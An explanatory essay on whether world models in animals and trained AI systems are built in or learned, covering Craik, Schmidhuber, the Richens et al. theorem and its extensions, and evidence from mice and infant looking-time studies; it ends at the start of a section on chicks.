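# World models in animals and in trained AI systems: built in or learned?

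## What is a world model, and what counts as built in?

A world model is an internal model that an agent can use to predict the next state of its surroundings from the present state and an action. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a rat, a child, a robot or a program that plays a video game. Animals seem to get part of their world models from evolution and part from experience. Artificial neural networks are mathematical functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They get their world models from training on data, within a structure that people chose. How much has to be in place before learning starts is an old dispute about minds, and it is now also a practical question for engineers.

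### From Craik to neural networks

Most histories of the idea start with the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. The overview *What are mental models?* traces the idea further back, to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as drawing a mental diagram of a state of affairs and experimenting on it.

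Craik broke prediction into three steps. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold translates the bridge into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, then translates the result back into a claim about the actual bridge. Machines can do this too. Craik's favourite example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a device of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It adds up oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum rises and falls as the water does. Craik counted it as a model because it has a similar "relation-structure" to the tide in the respects under consideration. He expected every model to break down somewhere, because it is a different thing from what it imitates. He thought animals can also model, in a more restricted way that still lets them represent a danger before it comes, and that natural selection explains why organisms can model at all. His chapter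 leaves open whether an animal inherits any particular model or has to learn it.

In 1990, Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* described a learning system with much the same division of labour. It has two neural networks. The controller picks actions, and the model network uses the latest input and the controller's action to predict the next input, including the readings of special "pain" and "pleasure" units. The model network learns from its prediction errors, and once trained it is used to calculate how a change in the controller's behaviour would change future pain. Ha and Schmidhuber returned to this line of work in *World Models* (2018), with larger networks and video games.

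### States, actions and transitions

Take a robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a wall at each end. The *state* is whatever one has to know about the present in order to predict the future; here it is the number of the robot's cell. The robot has two *actions*, left and right. The floor is slippery. When the robot tries to move, it reaches the next cell with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 its wheels spin and it stays put. Against a wall it always stays put. These facts fix the *transition function*, written P(s' | s, a): the probability that state s' follows when the robot takes action a in state s. For the action "right" the function is this table:

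| Present cell | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 | Next: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table for "left" is its mirror image, and the two together hold everything there is to know about how this small world changes.

Applying the table twice and adding the probabilities of the routes to each cell gives a prediction two steps ahead. Suppose the robot starts in cell 2 and tries to move right twice. It reaches cell 4 only if both moves succeed, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It ends in cell 3 if exactly one move succeeds. Either move could be the one that succeeds, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. It stays in cell 2 if both moves fail, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In symbols, P(s'' | s, a, a') = Σ P(s'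 | s, a) P(s'' | s', a'), where the sum runs over every intermediate state s'.

A learned model will be slightly inaccurate, so *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) counts as a world model any approximation of the transition function whose error stays within a stated bound. Small errors can grow when predictions build on one another. If the robot's model puts the chance of a successful move at 0.9 when the true chance is 0.8, it is wrong by 0.1 about one step. But it puts the chance of reaching cell 4 in two steps at 0.81 when the true chance is 0.64, which is wrong by 0.17. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, separates two levels of ability. A "predictor" handles single steps, while a "simulator" chains them into longer runs sound enough to base decisions on.

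Most agents also lack direct access to the state. If the robot has only a touch sensor that fires at a wall, it gets the same reading in cells 2, 3 and 4, so it has to combine the sensor with a memory of its moves to work out where it is. Schmidhuber designed the 1990 algorithm for this harder case, using recurrent networks, which carry activity over from one moment to the next.

### Two uses of one phrase

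Writers use "world model" both for knowledge of the current state, such as which cell a robot is in, and for knowledge of what will happen if the robot takes an action, such as going right. A pin on a map shows only the robot's location.

The first use goes back at least to 1970. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and uses "world model" to mean a set of logical statements about the state of the world at one moment. Change was represented separately by "operators", each with a list of statements to delete and a list to add. In the corridor example, ignoring slipping, the world model would be the single statement that the robot is in cell 2, and the operator "go right" would delete it and add that the robot is in cell 3. Programmers supplied both the statements and the operators. Richens and colleagues make the same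 distinction in present-day research. They reserve the term for predictive models, and exclude work on neural networks that applies it to representations of the environment's state alone. Under their definition, finding the robot's position represented in a network is not enough to show a world model, because that representation may not predict where the robot will go.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's racing-car experiment, the agent has a vision network, V, that compresses each video frame into 32 numbers, and a second network, M, that predicts the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and its own running memory. The controller that steers the car has only 867 weights, compared with more than four million in V. When the controller received only V's description of the present frame, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners, and its score averaged 632 over 100 random tracks. Adding M's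 internal activity raised the average to 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the task. Some of that gain may come from memory rather than foresight, since a single frame cannot show how fast the car is going and M's activity carries traces of earlier frames. The agent also never ran M forward to compare plans. Still, M is an *explicit* world model, a component that engineers designed to predict. An *implicit* one would be predictive information in a network that nobody designed to contain such a component.

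A further, independent distinction is whether a model predicts what follows from a given action or only what usually happens next. Suppose a network watches footage of the corridor without learning which commands the robot received, and the robot's driver chose "right" three times out of four. From cell 3, the network will learn to predict cell 4 with probability 0.6, cell 2 with 0.2 and no movement with 0.2. These probabilities are correct for that driver, but they can't be used to predict what happens if someone else presses "left". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) separates this kind of passive prediction from prediction conditioned on actions, but defines "world model" broadly enough to include both, as well as representations of state. Usage also varies by discipline. According to Chu and colleagues, a vision researcher may judge a world model by how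 good its generated frames look, while a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by reward) may judge it by whether it improves performance on a task.

### How training fills in the numbers

Nearly all modern networks acquire their weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by small steps in the direction that reduces the network's error. For example, suppose a model has one weight, q, which is its estimate of the chance that a move succeeds in the corridor and starts at 0.5. The error of each prediction is the squared gap between q and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because 80% of moves succeed, the average error over many moves is 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q², and the slope of that curve is 2(q − 0.8). At q = 0.5 the slope is −0.6, so the error falls as q rises. A step of one tenth of the slope raises q to 0.56, the next raises it to 0.608, and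 further steps bring it closer to 0.8, a value nobody entered into the model. Schmidhuber's model network minimised a similar error, summed over all its inputs and over time.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a network usually learns to predict text, images or video. Zhu describes a language model as learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across internet-scale text, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Nobody designed next-token prediction to teach a network how environments change, but the text describes many events, actions and their consequences, so Zhu thinks the network may learn this too.

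### Four places where structure can enter

The term "built in" is vague unless one says where the structure enters the learner. It can enter at four places before or apart from the learner's own experience, and each has a rough counterpart in animals.

| Place | In a network | In an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The error or reward that training works on | Drives, pain and pleasure, and signals that a prediction has failed |
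| Architecture | The kinds of unit, which connects to which, which weights are shared, the rule for changing them | Sense organs, cell types, the wiring plan between brain regions, the rules by which synapses change |
| Initial weights | Usually random numbers, sometimes weights from earlier training | The strengths of synapses as development leaves them, before the relevant experience |
| Choice and order of data | The dataset, its filtering, the sequence of training stages | Body and habitat, reflexes that direct the eyes and limbs, parental care, the timing of sensitive periods |

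All four are easy to identify in Schmidhuber's 1990 system. The objective is set by fixed desired values for the pain and pleasure units. The architecture consists of a recurrent controller and a recurrent model. The initial weights are random. The data depend on which of two training procedures is used. In one, the model trains first on randomly chosen sequences of interaction, and its weights then stay fixed while the controller learns. In the other, both learn at once, which focuses the model's training on situations the controller meets but risks what Schmidhuber called deadlock, in which the controller keeps repeating one action and the model never gets a chance to learn what the alternatives would do. Similarly, a corridor robot that always starts in cell 1 and always stops after three moves can learn nothing about the wall at the far end, however good its learning rule.

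In the same paper, Schmidhuber noted that a designer can sometimes write down the equations of the environment and use them as a "perfect" model instead of having the system learn one, though this requires outside knowledge. This approach gave the best results for the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Before learning, the average time to failure was about 25 time steps, and within a few hundred trials some runs lasted more than 1,000. The controller still had to learn how to balance the pole, but it no longer had to wait for a model of the cart and pole to be learned.

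Most networks today start from random weights, but their designers still build things into them through the other three rows. Ha and Schmidhuber's M began with no information about roads, but its designers had decided that it would make predictions, that it would predict V's 32 numbers rather than raw pixels, and that it would learn from 10,000 runs by a driver acting at random.

### What "innate" can mean

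For animals, the corresponding word is "innate", which has several meanings. The more useful definition is that a trait is innate if it is present because of the genome and development, and not because of the individual's experience of the thing it represents. On this definition, an animal could have an innate expectation about falling objects that only appears at three months, provided that watching objects fall did not produce it. Defining "innate" as "present at birth" would include anything a newborn may have learned in the womb and exclude teeth, which grow later without learning. Defining it as "typical of the species" would include the knowledge that fire burns, which people everywhere learn. "In the genes" is too loose, since every trait needs both genes and surroundings.

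What is innate may be machinery or content, and the two can be hard to separate. Imagine three engineers who each build a learner for the corridor. The first supplies a general network and a rule for changing its weights, which are machinery for learning. The second writes the figure 0.8 into the program, which is content because it is a fact about this floor. The third makes the network use the same weights for every cell, so that what it learns in cell 1 applies at once in cell 3. This is a choice of architecture, but it also builds in the claim that the floor behaves the same way everywhere except at the walls, which could be false. Standard image-recognition networks share weights across positions in the same way.

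Nativists hold that much content or specialised structure is innate. One nativist proposal, core knowledge, is that infants start with a few specialised systems for objects, agents, number and places. Empiricists hold that most content and structure comes from general learning from experience. Robert Long's *Nativism and Empiricism in Artificial Intelligence* extends the dispute to machines, where engineers also have to decide what a system should start with, a choice that doesn't arise when studying animals.

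In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Cameron Buckner defends a moderate empiricism that is more careful than the blank slate view and that he finds already in Locke and Hume. It allows the mind much innate equipment, including faculties such as perception, memory, attention and imagination, but no innate ideas. Buckner's counterpart in AI is a network with several specialised modules, each of which works on any subject matter. A moderate empiricist can therefore accept a complicated architecture, even one with a module for imagining outcomes. The disagreement with nativists is over structure tied to one domain, such as a component that represents solid objects before it has any data about them. The second engineer's shared weights are hard to place on either side. They would help with any world that repeats itself across space, which makes them more general than a fact about corridors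 but less general than memory.

### No learner without a bias

An *inductive bias*, or prior, is anything that makes a learner favour some conclusions over others before it sees the data. Every learner that goes beyond its data has one. Suppose each cell in the corridor has either a slippery floor or a carpet, and the robot has found that cells 1, 2 and 3 are slippery. Cell 4 could still be either. The second engineer's learner will predict a slippery floor, a learner that expects variety will predict carpet, and a learner with no bias will make no prediction. Cell 4 is slippery in exactly half of the possible corridors that match the first three cells, so on average over all of them, no method of guessing does better than a coin flip. David Wolpert proved general results of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems, in 1996.

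The theorems do not establish nativism. Their averaging gives a corridor with floors laid at random the same weight as one with the same floor throughout, and nobody thinks the actual world was picked at random from all the possible ones. Craik suggested that the actual world is easier to learn about because physical things are combinations of a few types of basic unit, so the same patterns recur in different places. If he was right, a learner with a broad preference for regularity might learn a lot with little built in that is specific to objects, animals or floors. But it might still need a great deal of such specific knowledge, at least to learn as quickly as a foal or a child, and the theorems do not settle which is true.

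Every learner has something built in, so the dispute can't be about whether anything is built in at all. The remaining questions are how much bias a learner needs, what kind, and who or what supplied it. Natural selection, working through development, supplies an animal's bias, and an engineer usually supplies a network's. Pretraining complicates the answer for networks. When a company adapts a pretrained model to a new task, the starting weights are a strong prior for that task, and most of what is in them came from gradient descent on text that other people wrote.

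## Does a capable agent need a world model at all?

The best-known argument that a capable agent doesn't need a world model comes from robotics. The STRIPS program kept a list of statements about a robot's surroundings and used it to work out a plan before the robot moved. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) proposed building robots without such a list. These robots have many simple parts running at the same time, each connecting its own sensing directly to its own action. One part might turn the wheels away from anything close while another heads for open floor. The parts communicate little with one another, and no central component holds a description of the room. Brooks reported that a series of these robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices.

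Suppose the robot in the slippery corridor only has to reach cell 5. The rule "go right" gets it there from any cell, given enough time, whether moves succeed nine times in ten or one time in ten. Measuring exactly how slippery the floor is would not help the robot do better. Richens and colleagues summarise Brooks's view as the claim that the world is its own best model. A robot may not need to predict its position if it can check it at every step.

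*Model-based* agents plan with an explicit world model, while *model-free* agents map situations to actions without one. An inaccurate model limits how well an agent can plan, and accurate models of real surroundings are hard to learn, so there is a practical reason to do without one. Model-free agents have also become fairly general. Richens and colleagues give the example of RT-2, a network that controls a robot and draws on knowledge from the web. However, researchers examining the internal activity of model-free networks have found signs of implicit world models in some of them, so an agent designed without a world model may still have learned one.

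### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) had argued for the opposite conclusion two decades before Brooks. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady against disturbances, such as a thermostat or the part of a cow's brain that controls its blood temperature. In the paper's setup, an event in the system and a response from the regulator together determine an outcome. The *entropy* of the outcomes measures how spread out they are, and it is zero if the same thing happens every time. Regulation is successful when this entropy is as low as possible. The theorem is that the simplest successful regulator gives one fixed response to each event in the system, so its responses are a function of the system's events.

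The proof first shows that an optimal regulator may vary its response to an event only if all of those responses lead to the same outcome. Suppose a heating system responds to a cold night sometimes with full heat and sometimes with half heat, so that the room ends up at two different temperatures. Shifting some probability towards whichever temperature is already more common overall would make the outcomes less spread out, so the system isn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore drop all but one of its responses to each event without changing the outcome, which leaves a function from events to responses.

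Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system. But it only lists which response goes with which event, and does not predict what happens next or what a different response would have done. Richens and colleagues point out that the function can even be constant. If a well-insulated box stays at one temperature whatever the weather as long as its lid is shut, the simplest optimal regulator keeps the lid shut, and by this definition it is a model of the weather. The measure of success is also odd, because a regulator that reliably held the cow's blood at a lethal temperature would count as perfect, since its outcomes would have zero entropy.

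Conant and Ashby admitted some of this. They noted that a more complicated regulator can be just as successful without being a model, and that "model" has so many possible definitions that choosing the right one could make almost any claim true, including their title. They still concluded that the brain must model its environment. In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield revisits the paper with later ideas from information theory and nonlinear dynamics.

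One of Conant and Ashby's examples shows that a regulator can act before an error occurs without having a predictive model. When cold air blows over a cow, its skin senses the cold and its body makes more heat before its blood cools. They consider this better than waiting for the blood to cool and then correcting the error, and they think higher animals evolved towards it. A fixed connection from cold skin to the muscles and liver would produce this apparent foresight, much as Brooks's robots connect sensing to action.

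### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result, about models that predict the next state. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that its transition probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other by some series of actions, so it can recover from any mistake. The corridor meets these conditions, but it would not if it had a pit that the robot could never climb out of.

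The agent is a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action, always the same one for the same history and goal. The theorem places no conditions on what is inside the agent or how it came about, and it doesn't require the agent to be rational in the economist's sense.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, such as "reach cell 5, then return to cell 2". The *depth* n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to weigh its chance of completing the repair against its chance of finding an engineer.

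An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, on every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must succeed at least 30% of the time.

For any such agent with n greater than 1, one can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

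|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the corridor's floor has become more slippery, so that a move now succeeds with probability 0.7, and that the agent can handle goals of depth 101. If the agent is as good as possible (δ = 0), the bound is √(0.42 / 100), or about 0.065. If it is only half as good as possible (δ = 0.5), the bound is √(0.42 / 50), or about 0.092. For an agent with δ = 0.9, which can fail at nine-tenths of what is achievable, the bound is again 0.065 if the agent maintains that standard up to depth 1,001. By this bound, an agent that performs poorly over long sequences must know as much about the floor as one that performs perfectly over shorter ones.

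The bound is less informative for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 101 and δ = 0 is about 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could behave as if the event never happened and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues conclude that less capable agents need only sparse models that cover the common transitions.

### Reading a probability off a choice

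The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. To find the chance that "right" takes the robot from cell 2 to cell 3, we give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. If it presses "right" at the start, *at most k* of its next 50 tries at moving right from cell 2 must succeed. If it presses "left" at the start, *more than k* must succeed. The opening press only commits the robot to one alternative. After each try the robot returns to cell 2, which it can always do eventually. Each try adds two steps to the goal, one for getting to cell 2 and pressing "right" and one for the outcome, so with the opening press the goal has a depth of 101.

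Once the robot has committed itself, nothing it does can change how many tries succeed, because that depends only on the floor. A capable agent therefore has to choose the alternative that the floor makes more likely. When k is 0, "more than k" is almost certain, and when k is 50, "at most k" is certain. Somewhere in between, the agent's first action switches. With P = 0.7 the relevant chances are these:

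| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Choice at δ = 0 | Choice at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.32 | 0.68 | more than k | more than k |
| 34 | 0.43 | 0.57 | more than k | either |
| 35 | 0.55 | 0.45 | at most k | either |
| 36 | 0.67 | 0.33 | at most k | at most k |

The best possible agent switches at k = 35, which gives an estimate of 35/50, or 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.5 can choose the less likely option when the two chances are close, but it has to switch at 34, 35 or 36, so the estimate falls between 0.68 and 0.72. The error is at most 0.02, well below the guaranteed limit of 0.092, because the general bound also has to hold in less convenient cases. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

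Planning computes behaviour from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning computes the goal from behaviour and a model. Richens and colleagues complete the set by computing the model from behaviour and goals. Their procedure is the same for every agent that meets the conditions and needs only the agent's choices, so in principle it could work on an AI system whose weights are private.

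The result depends on goals that take more than one step. In the same paper, Richens and colleagues also consider *myopic* agents, which pursue only what happens immediately after their next action. They prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices can't be used to narrow down any transition probability. For example, a robot in cell 2 whose goal is to be in cell 3 at the next step should press "right" whether a move succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.1. It has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

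### Agents that break the assumptions

No real agent is likely to meet a standard of competence on every goal up to a given depth, so Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents that don't. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 different states. Agents learned about it from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. At every depth tested, every agent failed completely on some goals, so the worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them.

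The procedure still worked fairly well. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. The error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the depth that an agent could handle with a low average failure rate, as in the theorem. Increasing the goal depth to 600 barely reduced the errors, to 0.155 and 0.031. The remaining error presumably came from the agents themselves, since longer bets can't recover the correct probability from an agent that has learned the wrong one.

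However, these agents were model-based. Each learned an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, though the procedure had no access to that model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the procedure tolerates uneven competence, but it is not evidence that model-free training produces a world model, because the researchers designed each agent to learn one.

### Randomness, hidden states and simpler goals

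Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions, one of which is that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Without that assumption, an agent could toss a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" for every k. Its choices would reveal nothing, yet it would still have at least half the best probability of success, so the extension requires δ to be below one half. It then uses the k at which the agent starts to favour "at most k". The guarantee is weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomise. For P = 0.7, 50 tries and δ = 0, the error is at most about 0.106, compared with 0.065.

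The other assumption is that the agent sees the full state. Cifuentes shows that the result for randomising agents still holds when the agent sees only partial or unreliable signals, and even when every state looks the same. A robot with no working sensors can't tell when it is in cell 2, but if it presses buttons at random for long enough, it will press "right" there 50 times. The floor determines how many of those tries succeed. Only the opening press requires any knowledge, and the robot may achieve the goal without finding out that it has. The argument relies on unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

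It also matters that the goals refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the agent can sense, and every cell gave the same reading, all behaviour would be equally good and nothing about the floor could be recovered from the agent's choices. Cifuentes leaves open how much could be recovered in less extreme cases. For animals, and for robots that learn from sensors, this may be the more important question. For example, the "pain" and "pleasure" units in Schmidhuber's 1990 system were inputs to the agent rather than facts about the true state.

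Cifuentes also reduces how general the agent has to be. Written out as a formal goal, a choice about 50 tries lists every possible order of successes and failures, which is 2⁵⁰ sequences, or about a million billion. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences each. For example, the corridor robot could choose between r successes in a row and ten failures in a row, which have probabilities of 0.7ʳ and 0.3¹⁰. The best possible agent chooses the successes up to r = 33 and the failures from r = 34, and only a value of P between about 0.697 and 0.701 fits that switch. In general, the error falls in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than in the original bound.

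### Knowing what causes what

An earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024), summarised by Richens and colleagues, concerns agents that have to cope with changes in the environment rather than new goals. An agent that can adapt to a large enough range of such changes must have learned a *causal* world model, one that includes which variables affect which. This takes more knowledge than the transition function contains. Suppose the state includes the air pressure and a barometer reading. The transition function gives the probability of each combination at the next step, which is enough for planning while everything works as usual. But the same probabilities would fit a world in which the barometer controls the air pressure, so an agent that knows only these probabilities can't predict whether moving the needle by hand will change the pressure.

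### Recoverable or used

The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that one can recover a world model from a capable agent's behaviour. They say explicitly that it doesn't show the agent uses one to plan, or what the agent can be said to know. Suppose an agent is a huge list of the right action for every history and every goal up to depth 101. It passes the test, and anyone who reads the entries for the 50-try goals can find the switch at 35. But 0.7 appears nowhere in the list, and the agent never predicts anything. If someone offered it the same bet with 60 tries, a goal of depth 121, the list would have no entry, while an agent with the transition table could still work out what to do.

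No real agent could store this list because, as Cifuentes points out, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real agent that did well on all of them would need a more compact method, and calculating from transition probabilities is the obvious candidate. So it is plausible that a very general agent has its world model in some usable form. But this argument assumes limited memory, which is not part of the theorem. It is also weaker for agents that handle only a modest set of goals, since a collection of special-purpose rules might be small enough to store.

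An agent may also have a good world model but plan badly with it, so its choices reveal less than it has learned. Richens and colleagues accept that examining a network's internal activity might then find what their procedure misses. They also show that if one assumes only that the agent acts competently according to its own model, which may be wrong, the same procedure recovers that model instead of the true probabilities.

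Another objection is that the theorem assumes something close to its conclusion. Choosing correctly between "at most 35" and "more than 35" successes is very nearly the same as answering a question about the floor. In Cifuentes's version, the agent has to compare two events that each happen fewer than ten times in a million, which few people would consider the everyday competence that a world model is supposed to explain. The objection has some force because the proofs rely on such goals, but milder versions are common in real life. Whether to attempt a repair or fetch help, or to cross a river here or look for a bridge, depends on how likely each option is to work. If an agent reliably chose well across many decisions like these, its choices would reveal a good deal about its surroundings, though perhaps not enough to estimate every transition probability to within 0.065.

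Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is right if it means that a general agent must contain the information in a world model, but it doesn't imply that engineers have to design a component to hold that information. Model-free training could still produce a general agent, with the world model implicit in the trained agent. So Brooks may have been right that a robot needs no designed-in model, even if a sufficiently general robot would end up with one. His office robots are not a counterexample to the theorem, because nobody showed that they could handle a wide range of long goals.

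The theorem applies to evolved and trained agents alike. Richens and colleagues write that a general agent must have "learned" its model, but the proof uses only the agent's choices and doesn't assume any learning. The theorem would hold for an animal born with all its responses fixed by its genes, just as it would for an equally capable network trained from random weights. Richens and colleagues suggest that evolution may have pushed animals toward having world models. An animal that could die on a failed first attempt has to choose well without practice, which requires knowledge of what its actions will do. The theorem doesn't show how much of that knowledge comes from the genome and how much from earlier experience of other things.

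Most animals are also much less general than the agents in the theorem. A robot that only ever has to reach cell 5 can just keep going right, which is the best rule whatever the chance of slipping, so we can't infer that chance from its behaviour. A bat that hunts moths may need to predict how a moth will turn, but it doesn't need to model how a stone rolls. For an animal that is competent only in a narrow niche, the theorem requires at most a partial model, which covers the transitions its goals depend on and leaves out events too rare to affect its success.

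## What do animals know about the world before experience?

Researchers study where an animal's world model comes from by removing the relevant experience and seeing what remains. They swap pups between parents, raise animals where certain events never happen, record from the brain before the eyes open, or test human infants as young as they can. None of these methods removes all experience. A rat pup turns and crawls in its nest before its eyes open, and a four-month-old infant has already spent months looking at objects.

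### Behaviour with nobody to copy

Oldfield mice and deer mice are closely related North American species that dig very different burrows. An oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel, which rises from the nest and stops short of the surface so that the mouse can break through in an emergency. A deer mouse digs one short tunnel to a nest. Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, gave pups of each species to parents of the other. Half of the fostered oldfield mice (8 of 16) dug an escape tunnel, compared with 22 of 53 raised by their own parents. No fostered deer mouse dug one. Oldfield mice also start digging at 17 days old, compared with 27 for deer mice, and deer mice raised by oldfield mice started no sooner. Greater strength doesn't explain the early start, because young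 oldfield mice are smaller than deer mice of the same age and run less on a wheel.

Copying was already an unlikely explanation because, according to *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation*, mice whose families have lived in laboratories for several generations still dig burrows like those of their wild relatives. Fostering also rules out subtler influences, such as how a mother treats her pups. It doesn't rule out influences in the womb, although Metz and colleagues expected the parents' effect to be greatest after birth.

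Mice also react to dangers they have never experienced. In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli* (2013), Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister put laboratory mice in a box with a shelter and showed them a dark disc growing on a screen overhead, much like an approaching bird. The mice either ran within a second or froze for a long time.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, uses both cases to argue that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. That may be right about behaviour, but an innate response doesn't require an innate prediction. A mouse can dig an escape tunnel without predicting a predator, by following a rule such as "dig upward from the nest and stop before the surface". In the other case, a fixed connection from "growing dark shape above" to "run" is enough, as it was for the cow in cold air.

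The mouse's alarm is innate, but the mouse needs a learned map to flee effectively. Ruben Vale, Dominic Evans and Tiago Branco (2017), in *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, found that fleeing mice run to where they remember a shelter being, and that they can learn this location in a single short visit. After the experimenters moved the shelter, the mice ran to where it had been.

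### What infants expect to see

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that infants don't search for a covered toy until they are about eight months old. But searching takes planning and hand control, so a younger infant might know where the toy is and be unable to get it. In the looking-time method, infants only have to look. An experimenter shows an infant the same event repeatedly until the infant looks at it much less than at first, a decline psychologists call habituation. The experimenter then shows two new events. If infants look longer at one of them, the experimenter infers that it differs more from what they had seen or expected.

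In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983), Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke used this method with four-month-olds. The infants watched a rod move from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Then they saw, without the block, either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. They looked longer at the pieces, as if they had taken the rod to be whole. Infants who had watched a stationary rod behind the block showed no preference. So four-month-olds seem to treat parts that move together as one object.

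Newborns gave the opposite result when Alan Slater and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1990. Infants a few days old looked longer at the whole rod, which suggests that they had seen two pieces. Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin found in 1995 that two-month-olds can perceive a whole rod if the block hides less of it. This change with age suggests learning, but the ability may be there at birth and hidden by weak eyesight in most experiments. Eloisa Valenza and colleagues reported in 2006 that newborns also perceive a whole object if it jumps between positions instead of gliding, perhaps because newborns see smooth motion poorly.

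The best-known experiment on hidden objects is in *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985). Infants watched a flat screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge. The experimenters then put a box in its path. In both test events, the rising screen hid the box. In one, the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in the other it swung all the way over, through the space where the box should have been. Infants looked longer at the second event. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden box still exists and that a screen can't pass through it. That would be knowledge of transitions, since it rules out some next states of the screen.

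Critics proposed a perceptual explanation. The full swing was the impossible event, but it also contained more movement and was what the infants had just been watching, and infants who aren't yet bored with something often prefer it to something new. Susan Rivera and colleagues (1999), in *The Drawbridge Phenomenon*, skipped the habituation stage and found that infants looked longer at the full swing whether or not it was physically possible. But Baillargeon had reported in 1987 that infants had no such preference when there was no box in the screen's path. In 2004, Su-hua Wang, Baillargeon and Laura Brueckner found that four-month-olds looked longer at other kinds of impossible events without being habituated first. The perceptual explanation is a serious one for the drawbridge, but critics need a different version of it for each of the many displays tested since.

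Spelke later developed the core knowledge proposal. In *Core Knowledge* (2007), she and Katherine Kinzler suggest that later learning builds on systems for objects, agents, number and places, and perhaps a fifth for social partners. Under the object system's three principles, an object holds together, moves along a continuous path without passing through other objects, and affects another object only by touching it. These principles apply to objects in general, not to particular ones such as a cup, and they don't include gravity. In *Origins of Knowledge* (1992), Spelke and colleagues reported that four-month-olds look longer when a ball seems to have fallen through a shelf, but not when it seems to have stopped in mid-air.

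An empiricist could explain the same pattern as learning. Everything an infant sees follows a continuous path, but some things, such as lamps, birds and balloons, stay up, so a learner should become sure of continuity before falling. By four months, an infant who is awake for nine hours a day has had more than 1,000 hours of seeing, with people and objects constantly passing in front of one another. Experience can also change infants' expectations within minutes. Johnson, Dima Amso and Jonathan Slemmer (2003), in *Development of Object Concepts in Infancy*, tracked the eyes of four-month-olds while a ball rolled behind a screen and out again. The infants seldom looked ahead to where the ball would come out. After two minutes of watching it roll with no screen in the way, they looked ahead about as often as six-month-olds.

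Researchers could settle the question only by raising infants in a place where no object ever passes behind another, which nobody can do to a child.

### Chicks and hidden objects

Researchers can control everything a chick sees from the time it hatches. It sees well and walks within about a day, so they can keep it in the dark until the experiment starts. Chicks also *imprint*, which means they become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life, normally their mother, and try to stay near it. An experimenter can therefore replace the mother with a red ball, hide the ball, and watch where the chick goes, without having to interpret how long it looks at something.

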